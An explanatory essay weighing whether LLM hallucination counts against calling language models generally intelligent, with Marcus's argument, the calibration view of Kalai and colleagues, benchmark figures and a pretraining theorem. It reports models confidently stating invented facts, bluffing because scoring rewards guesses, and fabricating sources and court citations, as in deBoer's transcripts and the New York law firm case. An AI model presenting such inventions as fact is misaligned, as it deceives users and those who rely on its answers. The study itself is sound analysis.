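# Hallucination and the Case Against Calling Language Models Generally Intelligent

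## What hallucination is and how it is used to deny general intelligence

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sometimes invent court cases, book titles, dates and details of people's lives, and the inventions read like the true sentences around them. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* recounts an early example from 2023, when a federal judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 because a lawyer had used ChatGPT to draft a brief that relied on more than six cases that never happened.

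Some critics argue that such errors count against general intelligence, because a system that cannot tell what it has learnt from what it has made up lacks something that general intelligence requires. General intelligence here means broad cognitive competence of the kind we credit to people, though researchers disagree about how broad and reliable it must be. Other researchers regard hallucination as a fault in how models handle uncertainty, which better training and access to documents can reduce. Still others point out that people make comparable errors and still count as generally intelligent.

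### How a model answers, and how it goes wrong

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they have it predict the next word, or fragment of a word, throughout a very large body of text, and adjust billions of internal numbers (the weights) whenever the prediction is off. This produces a base model, which can assign a probability to any continuation of any text. Nobody labels the training sentences true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model is given only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall pattern. In post-training, developers use feedback and rewards to adjust the base model's behaviour so that it answers a question, whereas a base model might continue it with more questions.

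When a user enters text, the model computes probabilities for the next word, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many products also use retrieval, which fetches documents when the user asks a question so that the model can base its answer on them. Without retrieval, the model can use only the user's text and its own weights.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon University, 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama gave a title about learning and playing games, and dated it to 2007 at MIT. All three titles and years are wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001.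 But each title is plausible for a dissertation in that field, so a reader without a library catalogue would have no reason to doubt it.

Checking those answers requires information from outside the conversation, and researchers call errors of this kind extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text that the user supplied. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The question itself contains the answer, one, yet a DeepSeek model returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and models from other companies gave answers as high as 7. A summary that misstates a figure from its source report also contains an intrinsic hallucination. The distinction matters for retrieval, because fetching a document turns a question about the world into a question about supplied text, and a model given the right document can still misreport it.

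Some writers prefer other terms to "hallucination". Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* calls the errors guesses, and Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* calls them bullshit. Another candidate is confabulation, a term from clinical psychology for filling a gap in memory with invented content without noticing or intending to deceive. The terms also imply different explanations of the errors, since someone who guesses, unlike a patient who confabulates, usually knows it.

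### Three answerers

Suppose three people, called the bluffer, the abstainer and the hedger, take a test of 100 questions. Each knows the answers to the same 60 and has no idea about the other 40, where a guess has a one in ten chance of being right. The bluffer guesses on all 40 and presents the guesses as knowledge. The abstainer writes "I don't know" for all 40. The hedger makes the same guesses as the bluffer but marks each one as a guess.

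| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy | Falsehoods presented as fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% | 36 |
| Abstainer | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 0 |
| Hedger | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so abstention, or declining to answer, counts as failure. A model that bluffs therefore scores higher than one that abstains, although only the bluffing model has misled anyone. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models, one that signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates and one that guesses whenever it is unsure. The guessing model outscores the other on any test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for everything else.

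OpenAI has published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model therefore scores slightly higher on accuracy, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

If each wrong answer loses a point, the order reverses, because the bluffer drops to 28 while the abstainer keeps 60. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds 50%, which is called the confidence threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues calculate in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that the threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer loses three points.

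Different tests use different denominators for the "hallucination rate". The bluffer's 36 false answers are 36% of all the questions and 100% of the questions it failed to get right. Both figures are correct, but a reader learns very little from either without knowing its denominator.

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. About 80% of the claims that they hold with 80% confidence should be true. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds the actual rate of being right. The bluffer presents 100 answers as certain but only 64 are true, so the bluffer is overconfident by 36 percentage points. The hedger is certain of 60 answers, all of which are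 right, and gives each of the other 40 a 10% chance, of which four are right. The hedger is perfectly calibrated, despite knowing nothing more than the bluffer.

The bluffer may know exactly which 40 answers are guesses and keep quiet because the test gives no credit for admitting it, or may be unable to tell the 40 invented answers from the 60 remembered ones. The answer sheet would be identical in both cases, so it can't show why the bluffer bluffs. Much of the dispute over language models is about which case a model resembles.

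### The disqualification argument

The case against general intelligence has no settled name. "The disqualification argument" will do, and it has four premises.

1. Language models regularly assert falsehoods as confidently as truths.
2. They do so because they lack a capacity to tell truth from invention, and not merely because they lack facts or are rewarded for guessing.
3. General intelligence requires that capacity.
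4. Training and retrieval cannot supply it.

The conclusion is that language models are not generally intelligent and that more work along the same lines will not make them so. Premises 2 and 3 together imply the conclusion for today's models. Premise 1 is the observation that premise 2 is supposed to explain. Premise 4 is meant to answer the obvious reply that the gap is real but engineers are about to close it.

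The clearest statement of the argument is a short explainer by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks on these grounds since 2001. Its exact date is uncertain, but mid-2024 is the best guess. The text was online by 6 October 2024, and a reader commenting beneath it refers to "the late great" Daniel Kahneman and Daniel Dennett, so the comment was written after Dennett's death in April of that year. Comments mostly arrive within days of a post. If that is right, Marcus was writing shortly before OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, in September 2024.

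People say untrue things, Marcus writes, because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. He argues that language models do not lie, because they have no intentions, egos or financial interests, and that their errors come from a different process. Models make these errors, he says, because they cannot distinguish truth from falsehood, have no reliable reasoning to guarantee their inferences, and cannot check their own work. Their true and false statements both come from the same statistical reconstruction of which words are likely in a context. Cleaner data would not eliminate the errors, because the process that lets a model generalise beyond its training text also produces fabrications.

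Marcus argues that the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be machines that "can reliably reason and plan about a wide swathe of the world". AGI is not an attempt to recreate humans, he says, and nobody wants a machine that lies or has psychiatric disorders. The fact that people also make mistakes does not fix the limitations of the current approach. He expects the field to do better eventually, "probably" with systems of a different structure, in which facts are "first-class citizens" and not something developers hope to get for free with enough data.

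The four premises simplify Marcus's argument a little. The disqualification argument leaves out his separate complaint about unreliable reasoning, which would stand even if models never invented a fact. Premise 4 is also stronger than anything he claims in the explainer, which does not discuss retrieval. He addresses people who "aspire to AGI", so his target is a research programme as much as any particular model.

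### What each premise claims

Premise 1 is about behaviour and is the easiest of the four to check. The security specialist Bruce Schneier writes in much the same words, in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, that a model will be as confident when it is completely wrong as when it is right. He adds that its mistakes do not cluster around hard topics the way a person's do, so it might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Marcus's favourite example, which he retells in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, came from a reader in 2023. A chatbot had said that Marcus had a pet chicken named Henrietta, when he has no chicken. The premise claims that models make such errors regularly, not that they make them most of the time, and how often current models do so depends heavily on the model and the test.

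Premise 2 is about why models hallucinate, and its wording has to exclude two other explanations. A model may assert something false because the fact never reached it in training, or because its developers rewarded answers and gave no reward for "I don't know". These causes are hard to separate in practice. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both as contributors without separating them by experiment. The paper's own design compares items that are real but obscure with items for which no answer exists. The model is about equally unable to retrieve the fact in either case, but the honest reply differs, so the comparison can show the effect of incentives while holding ignorance roughly constant.

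The critic claims that language models lack something beyond facts and incentives. Psychologists would call it metacognition, the monitoring of one's own knowledge, which includes sensing when one does not know something. Metacognition is different from accuracy. For example, someone who repeats a mistake from an encyclopaedia says something false but did not make it up, and could say where the belief came from.

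In *LLM Hallucination Seems Like a Very Big Problem, Not a Mere Speedbump* (August 2025), the essayist Freddie deBoer argues for premise 2 from a small experiment. He asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for quotations and citations on very specific questions, and they supplied sources that did not exist. When he objected, they apologised, vouched for the next source, and invented that one as well. DeBoer asks why ChatGPT would offer a fake source if it can identify the source as fake once challenged. He answers that no thinking mind was there to notice. The models had produced text that looked like a satisfactory response, and his challenge prompted them to produce a different one. The same exchange could also mean that the model has some ability to spot inventions but doesn't use it until asked, or that it agrees with any objection it gets. We can't tell from his transcripts which of these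 is right, because he challenged only sources that were in fact fake.

Premise 3 is about the concept of general intelligence, so error rates alone cannot establish it. It was one of the points at issue in a 2026 exchange in *Nature* over whether current models are already generally intelligent. Marcus's version depends largely on the word "reliably". If general intelligence means reliable reasoning across a wide range of subjects, then something close to premise 3 follows from the definition, and anyone who rejects the premise has to dispute the definition.

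The last premise is a forecast. Marcus supports it in *The definition of insanity is doing the same thing over and over* by pointing out that Gemini, Mistral, Llama and Grok all hallucinate. He concludes that the cause is something they share rather than a bug in one product, and that the field needs approaches based on different ideas. In a later post, *AI literacy, hallucinations, and the law*, he maintains that models still cannot check their own output or flag what they have made up.

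Computer scientists with no stake in the AGI debate have made similar points. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Scientific American that there is no way to guarantee that a model's output is factual. He proposes placing the model in a larger system with human or automated verifiers. Whether that would count against premise 4 depends on whether one is assessing the model or the product built around it, since the product may be able to check claims that the model cannot. Critics and defenders do not always say which they mean.

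### Where the rival views attack

The calibration view denies premises 2 and 4. Its main proponents are Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper. The company has an obvious interest in the answer. They accept premise 1, and they agree with Marcus that a base model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true, a point popular accounts often get wrong. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern and appear too rarely for a model to learn them.

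Kalai and colleagues disagree with him about later training. They argue that it could teach a model to abstain on such facts, and that it only partly succeeds because developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing. They describe hallucination as an unintended result of objectives and incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency", which directly contradicts premise 2.

OpenAI rejects premise 4. It calls the inevitability of hallucination a common misconception, since a model can always decline to answer. It adds that knowing one's limits can take less ability than knowing the answer. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

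A supporter of the calibration view can accept premise 3, that general intelligence requires the ability to tell truth from invention, and still argue that models already have this ability or can acquire it.

The comparison with humans challenges premise 3. People misremember, bluff and overrate their own certainty, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, so confident falsehood cannot be disqualifying in itself. Marcus answers in the explainer that human failings set no standard for machines. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, a reply to the neural network pioneer, he adds that the same error can have many different underlying causes. Whatever led a model to claim that he had a chicken named Henrietta, he writes, is not what happens when he forgets where he put his car keys. He says he has never met a person who made up something so outlandish, except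 as a joke.

Given this second answer, the comparison with people has to show that they, too, often cannot tell their memories from their inventions, and that they still count as generally intelligent. Showing that they are often wrong is not enough, because premise 3 requires a capacity, and a capacity can fail occasionally without being absent.

It also matters which people models are compared with. Kalai and colleagues compare them with students who bluff in an exam. Such students know which answers they invented, so if models are like them, premise 2 is false and premise 3 hardly matters. A patient who confabulates after a brain injury does not know which answers are invented. If models are more like this patient, premise 2 may well be true, and the defence has to be that such a patient can still be a generally intelligent person in most other respects.

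## How often current models state falsehoods

Premise 1 claims that models still often state falsehoods. Whether they resemble the bluffing student or the confabulating patient matters only if that claim is true. The error rate depends on the model, the questions and the denominator used to calculate it.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The most direct measurements come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The answers are short and exact, such as a name, date or number,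 and only an expert in the field should know them.

The model under test gets no documents or search tool, so it has to rely on its weights. Under its instructions, it should answer only if it is confident, and abstaining is better than answering incorrectly.

A second model then grades each reply. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A reply of 25 counts as partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and 28.0 counts as incorrect. If the model says it isn't certain of the value, the grader records an abstention.

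A correct answer earns one point, an incorrect answer loses one, and everything else scores zero. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and two other figures:

- Index = 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partially correct answers + abstentions)

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it is wrong as often as it is right, or if it abstains from every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have come fourth among the 36 they first tested.

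### What an 86% hallucination rate means

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, with an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20. The index is the number of correct answers per 100 questions minus the number of incorrect ones, so GPT-5.5 must have given 37 false answers per 100 questions. Those make up 86% of the 43 questions it failed to answer correctly. It abstained on the other 6, though a few of those may have been partially correct answers.

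GPT-5.5 therefore had a hallucination rate of 86%, although far fewer than 86% of its answers were false. If we treat all 6 remaining replies as abstentions, the same 37 false answers give three different percentages.

| Denominator | Questions | False answers as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 100 | 37% |
| Questions the model answered | 94 | 39% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 43 | 86% |

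The 86% figure shows that GPT-5.5 nearly always answers even when it doesn't know something, which is close to what critics mean when they say that models don't recognise their own ignorance. The 39% figure is a better guide to how many of the model's answers to distrust, but it applies only to questions as hard as these.

The hallucination rate can also rise while a model gives fewer false answers. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, or about 49 false answers per 100 questions. GPT-5.5 gave 12 fewer, but its hallucination rate was higher because it answered more questions correctly and hardly ever abstained on the rest.

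### From barely above zero to about 50

When Artificial Analysis released its *AA-Omniscience* test in 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one, according to the announcement. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at only 4.8. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 33 by March 2026, according to a copy of the *AA-Omniscience* page from that month. In September, the same page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first, with 44.

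The latest scores are higher again, but they come from a different version of the test. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. The new version has 3,000 questions, half as many as the old one, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between models, and it warns that most models score lower as a result. Claude Fable 5.1 is an exception, up from 43 in September.

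The rise from 44 to 54 is therefore not an exact measure of progress. It may understate the improvement because the remaining questions are harder, but two other factors could make it overstate the improvement. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grading of several tests, including AA-Omniscience, and reported that scores rose slightly. The original developers had also tested candidate questions on 2025 models to make sure the questions were hard enough. This put those models at a disadvantage, so part of the later rise may reflect the fact that the questions were not selected to be hard for newer models.

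Neither effect looks large enough to explain a rise of about 50 points in a year. Memorisation of the published questions doesn't explain it either. Artificial Analysis has released some of the questions and kept the rest private, and across 86 models the average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

Models that score about the same on the index can still differ greatly. The next table shows results for five of them per 100 questions. Some entries are calculated from figures that Artificial Analysis publishes, and one row's total is a point off 100 because of rounding.

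| Model | Test | Correct | False | Neither | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

GPT-5.5's results resemble the bluffer's, and Gemini 4 Carbon's are close to the abstainer's.

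Premise 1 was clearly true of GPT-5.5 in April, when it answered more than a third of these questions falsely despite being told to answer only if confident. It is still true of Claude Fable 5.1, which knows more than any other model on the list but gives a false answer to about one question in five. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a false answer to about one in twenty questions meant for experts, so saying that it "regularly" states falsehoods is already a stretch. A critic can reply that one in twenty is too many for a system that people consult as an authority. That is a fair complaint about the product, but a weaker claim than premise 1.

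A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, 1%, so it must have abstained from nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the latest results, 4%, but its index is not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

News reports sometimes confuse these figures. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes the 4.2% to AA-Omniscience v1.1, but Artificial Analysis gives the model a rate of 11% on that benchmark. The 4.2% may be the share of all questions that Gemini 4 Carbon got wrong, which is between 4% and 5%. It may also be Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate, attributed to Carbon by mistake.

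### Humanity's First Exam

AA-Omniscience tests models on questions that most people could not answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, collects 544 questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture but require the same skill. More than half of the families include pictures. The team kept an original only if at least three out of four people solved it without tools, and kept a question only if at least one model from a test panel failed it at least once in four attempts.

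They then asked 18 models every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. People got 91% of the original questions right. The team's main measure is much stricter. To pass a family, a model must answer each of its four questions correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure, the five best models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18, fell from 69% on single tries to 19%.

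Some of this drop comes from compounding. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right each time, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half from questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. In those mixed cases the model could evidently find the answer, so a missing fact cannot be the whole explanation.

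Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, including misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the errors by cause. When they repeated the exercise with Gemini 4 Carbon, the two models' classifications matched in 84% of cases. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. When the team reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

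A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture has produced an intrinsic hallucination, since its answer contradicts the picture. But a person who miscounts has misperceived something, and we wouldn't normally say they made it up. Most of the errors in this test therefore have little to do with telling memory from invention. The most relevant errors are the 8% of wrong answers in which a model overlooked a changed detail and answered the familiar version of a question, or accepted a false premise. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the team had changed the condition that answer depends on.

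The study is more useful for assessing the other half of premise 1, that models assert falsehoods *as confidently* as truths. Kelly and colleagues measured how often models expressed doubt or offered an alternative when they answered wrongly. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%, and the second judge found somewhat lower figures for all three. Most wrong answers therefore came without any warning. But the team did not record hedging in correct answers, so we can't tell whether models hedge more when they are wrong, which would make their falsehoods somewhat less confident than their truths.

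### Long documents and summaries

Both tests call for short answers, but many people use models to read long documents and write about them. Artificial Analysis tests this kind of work with Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a set of 120 legal tasks built with Harvey, a legal AI company. The model reads a case file and writes a memo, a deposition summary or another document a lawyer might need. A checking model then lists statements that contradict the file, cite passages that aren't in it or have no basis in it. A second check reviews each item and removes the doubtful ones.

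The lowest figure so far is 0.03 material hallucinations per task, which Artificial Analysis reports for GPT-6.2 Astra. That is about one for every 33 tasks, which is impressive given how many statements a legal memo contains. But the best overall score on the same test is only 20.8%, from a specialised model, Astra for Law 6.2. To get full credit for a task, a model must satisfy all 44 to 90 items on a checklist and avoid any material hallucination. GPT-6.2 Astra seldom invents anything about the file, so when it loses credit, the cause is nearly always a missed checklist item.

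The check compares the document only with the case file and ignores citations to case law and statutes. It could therefore count zero hallucinations in a brief full of invented court cases, like the New York law firm's.

At least one model has done less well at ordinary summaries. Vectara, another company that tests models, measures how often they invent facts when summarising a document. CodingFleet, which sells access to the models it compares, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 12.0% on Vectara's test in 2026, and it considers any rate above 10% concerning. Yet the same model ranked second on AA-Omniscience at the time, with an index of 26.

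### Why the rankings disagree

Claude Opus 4.7 could do well on one test and badly on the other because they measure different abilities. AA-Omniscience requires a model to know obscure facts and to abstain when it doesn't. Neither ability helps much with summarizing, where the model is given the facts and has to avoid adding to them.

Claude Opus 5.5 shows a similar split. It ranks second on AA-Omniscience v1.1 but twelfth of 18 on Humanity's First Exam, where a model that knows a great deal can still miscount. Its low rank on the exam is partly due to the scoring. Safety filters made Opus 5.5 refuse to answer on 1.6% of its attempts, and Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, although it is not a hallucination. The refusals lowered its consistency score by more than 4 points.

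Rankings can also differ when they are based on the same answers. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest index. Which model is best depends on the penalty for a false answer. With no penalty, Fable beats Carbon by 68 to 59. With the one-point penalty used in the index, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. The two would tie if the penalty were a little over half a point. Someone who uses a model to brainstorm and checks everything afterwards might reasonably prefer Fable, while someone who can't check the answers should prefer Carbon.

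### What the tests leave out

None of these figures measures how often a model misleads people in everyday use. Artificial Analysis and the Google team both selected questions that were difficult for models, and most of what people ask a chatbot is neither expert trivia nor a visual puzzle. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 questions someone asks are as hard as those in AA-Omniscience. From those hard questions alone, GPT-5.5 would give about 2 false answers per 100 questions asked, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 1 per 400. Nobody has published the real share of hard questions, which must differ greatly between a doctor and a teenager doing homework. Many products also let the model search the web, which AA-Omniscience does not allow.

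Some organisations have tested models on questions closer to what the public might ask. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online, and several repeated misinformation, some even after Full Fact had published an article on the claim. Fact-checkers choose claims that are already fooling people, so this too is a sample of hard questions.

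*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. The headline calls all of these answers wrong, although some may have been abstentions.

Counts of real incidents have the opposite problem, because they have no denominator. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases. These incidents show that false statements from models still get past professionals who have strong reasons to check. The increase doesn't prove that models have become worse, since the number would also rise if more lawyers used AI or if judges became better at spotting its mistakes. Calculating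 a rate would require knowing how many filings lawyers had drafted with AI and how many of those were sound, and no court collects that information.

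## Why training on text produces confident falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining can cause a language model to hallucinate even if every sentence in the training text is true. They assume nothing about how the model works inside. Their result matters for Premise 2, which is that hallucination comes from a missing capacity, because it shows that the same errors can have another cause.

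### From judging texts to producing them

The proof starts with a set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish. Each text is either valid or an error. For hallucination, an error is a text with at least one falsehood, and "I don't know" counts as valid. A base model assigns a probability to every text, so its error rate is the total probability it assigns to errors. The proof assumes that the training text comes from a source that never produces an error.

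A model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs under this definition, and neither does a model that only repeats true sentences from its training text. Both are bad at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of the source. The theorem therefore has to relate a model's errors to how well it does that task.

To make the connection, Kalai and colleagues use the model as a judge. Suppose we give the judge a test in which half of the items come from the training source and the other half are errors picked at random. It accepts a text as valid if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The classification error is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. The theorem states:

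error rate ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

A model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which the judge misclassifies texts using the model's probabilities, minus two corrections. The first, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, and is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source assign to the texts the judge accepts.

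The factor of two arises because errors make up half of the test and are weighted equally, so each one accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. If the judge wrongly accepts an error, the model must have given that text a probability above 1/|E|. That text therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's classification error.

Wrongly rejecting valid texts has the same effect, though the argument takes more steps. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of what the source produces. Those texts are all valid, and they make up 5% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also gives 10% of its probability to texts that the judge rejects. The valid texts among them account for very little of that 10%, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are few of them compared with the errors. Nearly all of the 10% therefore goes to errors, so the model's error rate is again about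 twice the 5% of the test that the judge got wrong.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards the model for giving high probability to the training text. If the model gave too little total probability to the texts that the judge accepts, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would improve the fit. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the improvement available from a tiny rescaling of this kind, so δ is zero once no such rescaling improves the fit. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

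### One unknown birthday

Suppose the source always gives the right date when it mentions the birthday of a woman named Mia. If we ignore leap years, 364 dates are wrong, and the two valid replies are the right date and "I don't know". The next table applies the theorem to four models. Only the model in the top row had Mia's birthday in its training text.

| Reply about Mia's birthday | Classification error | δ | Minimum error rate under the theorem | Actual error rate |
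|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right date, from training | 0% | 0 | None | 0% |
| Any date, all equally likely | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always the same wrong date | 50.1% | 1 | None | 100% |
| Always "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |

The model that treats all dates as equally likely gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the judge's cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. That is a mistake only for the true date, which makes up half of the test. The theorem then implies an error rate of at least 99.5%, very close to the actual figure.

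The model that always abstains escapes the bound because it puts all its probability on a reply that the source never gives about Mia, which raises δ to 1. It is no better at judging answers. A model that always gives the same wrong date has the same δ, so poor calibration doesn't make a model truthful.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can list all the facts missing from a training text, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how common they are. Suppose a training text has 1,000 sentences about birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. If we remove one sentence at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain that person's birthday. The removed sentence is like a new one from the same source, so about 20% of new birthday sentences should concern people whose birthdays aren't in the training text.

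A calibrated base model writes about people whose birthdays are missing from its training data roughly as often as the source does, and gives equally specific dates. But it can only guess them. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues point out that someone could choose the true dates at random after training without changing anything. The model guesses about one in 365 correctly, so if these people account for about 20% of the birthdays in the source, it should err on about 20% of birthdays overall.

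The model may have memorised every once-seen birthday, but their number matters because it indicates how many other birthdays the training text left out.

The 20% is also approximate. The formal bound subtracts three terms: δ, a small term that depends on the number of possible answers, and a sampling term that shrinks as the training text grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is less than 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion.

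Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because the bound already allows for it. A calibrated model abstains as often as its training text does, and the writers of that text abstain when they lack the answer. Obituary writers give a date because they know it, so a model that imitates obituaries will give one even when it hasn't learnt the correct date.

Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Both papers show that the minimum can't be raised much. In the later one, Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every fact in its training text. If it hasn't memorised the answer to a question, it abstains as often as the source would and otherwise picks an answer at random. This algorithm is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is almost exactly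 the share of facts that appear only once.

### Capitals, letters and references

Models seldom get the capital of a country wrong. Each capital appears many times in the training text, so the share of facts seen only once is close to zero and the bound requires no errors. Spelling is easy because it follows patterns. Kalai and colleagues compare this with image recognition. An algorithm can learn to label photos as cats or dogs, but however advanced it was, it would always make errors if asked to label each photo with the pet's birthday.

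Language models miscount letters for another reason. DeepSeek's model miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK even though it wasn't missing any facts. It receives text in fragments, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets the right number. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the first model was a poor one for this task.

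Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", the model's only input is "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", the model will be wrong at least half the time, even with unlimited training text.

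Invented references are harder to explain. A published article usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page, a CV and other articles' reference lists. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but they don't test it.

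This gap matters because critics rely heavily on examples of invented references. The court cases in the New York law firm example and the nonexistent sources in deBoer's look more like this problem than like unknown birthdays. The general theorem still applies to them, since a base model will produce fake references if its probabilities don't separate them from real ones. But the theorem doesn't explain why the probabilities fail to separate them, which is what premise 2 is about.

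### An experimental test

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between hallucination and facts seen only once in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often the records recurred.

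As the share of records seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%. But the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased, so the result is consistent with the theorem.

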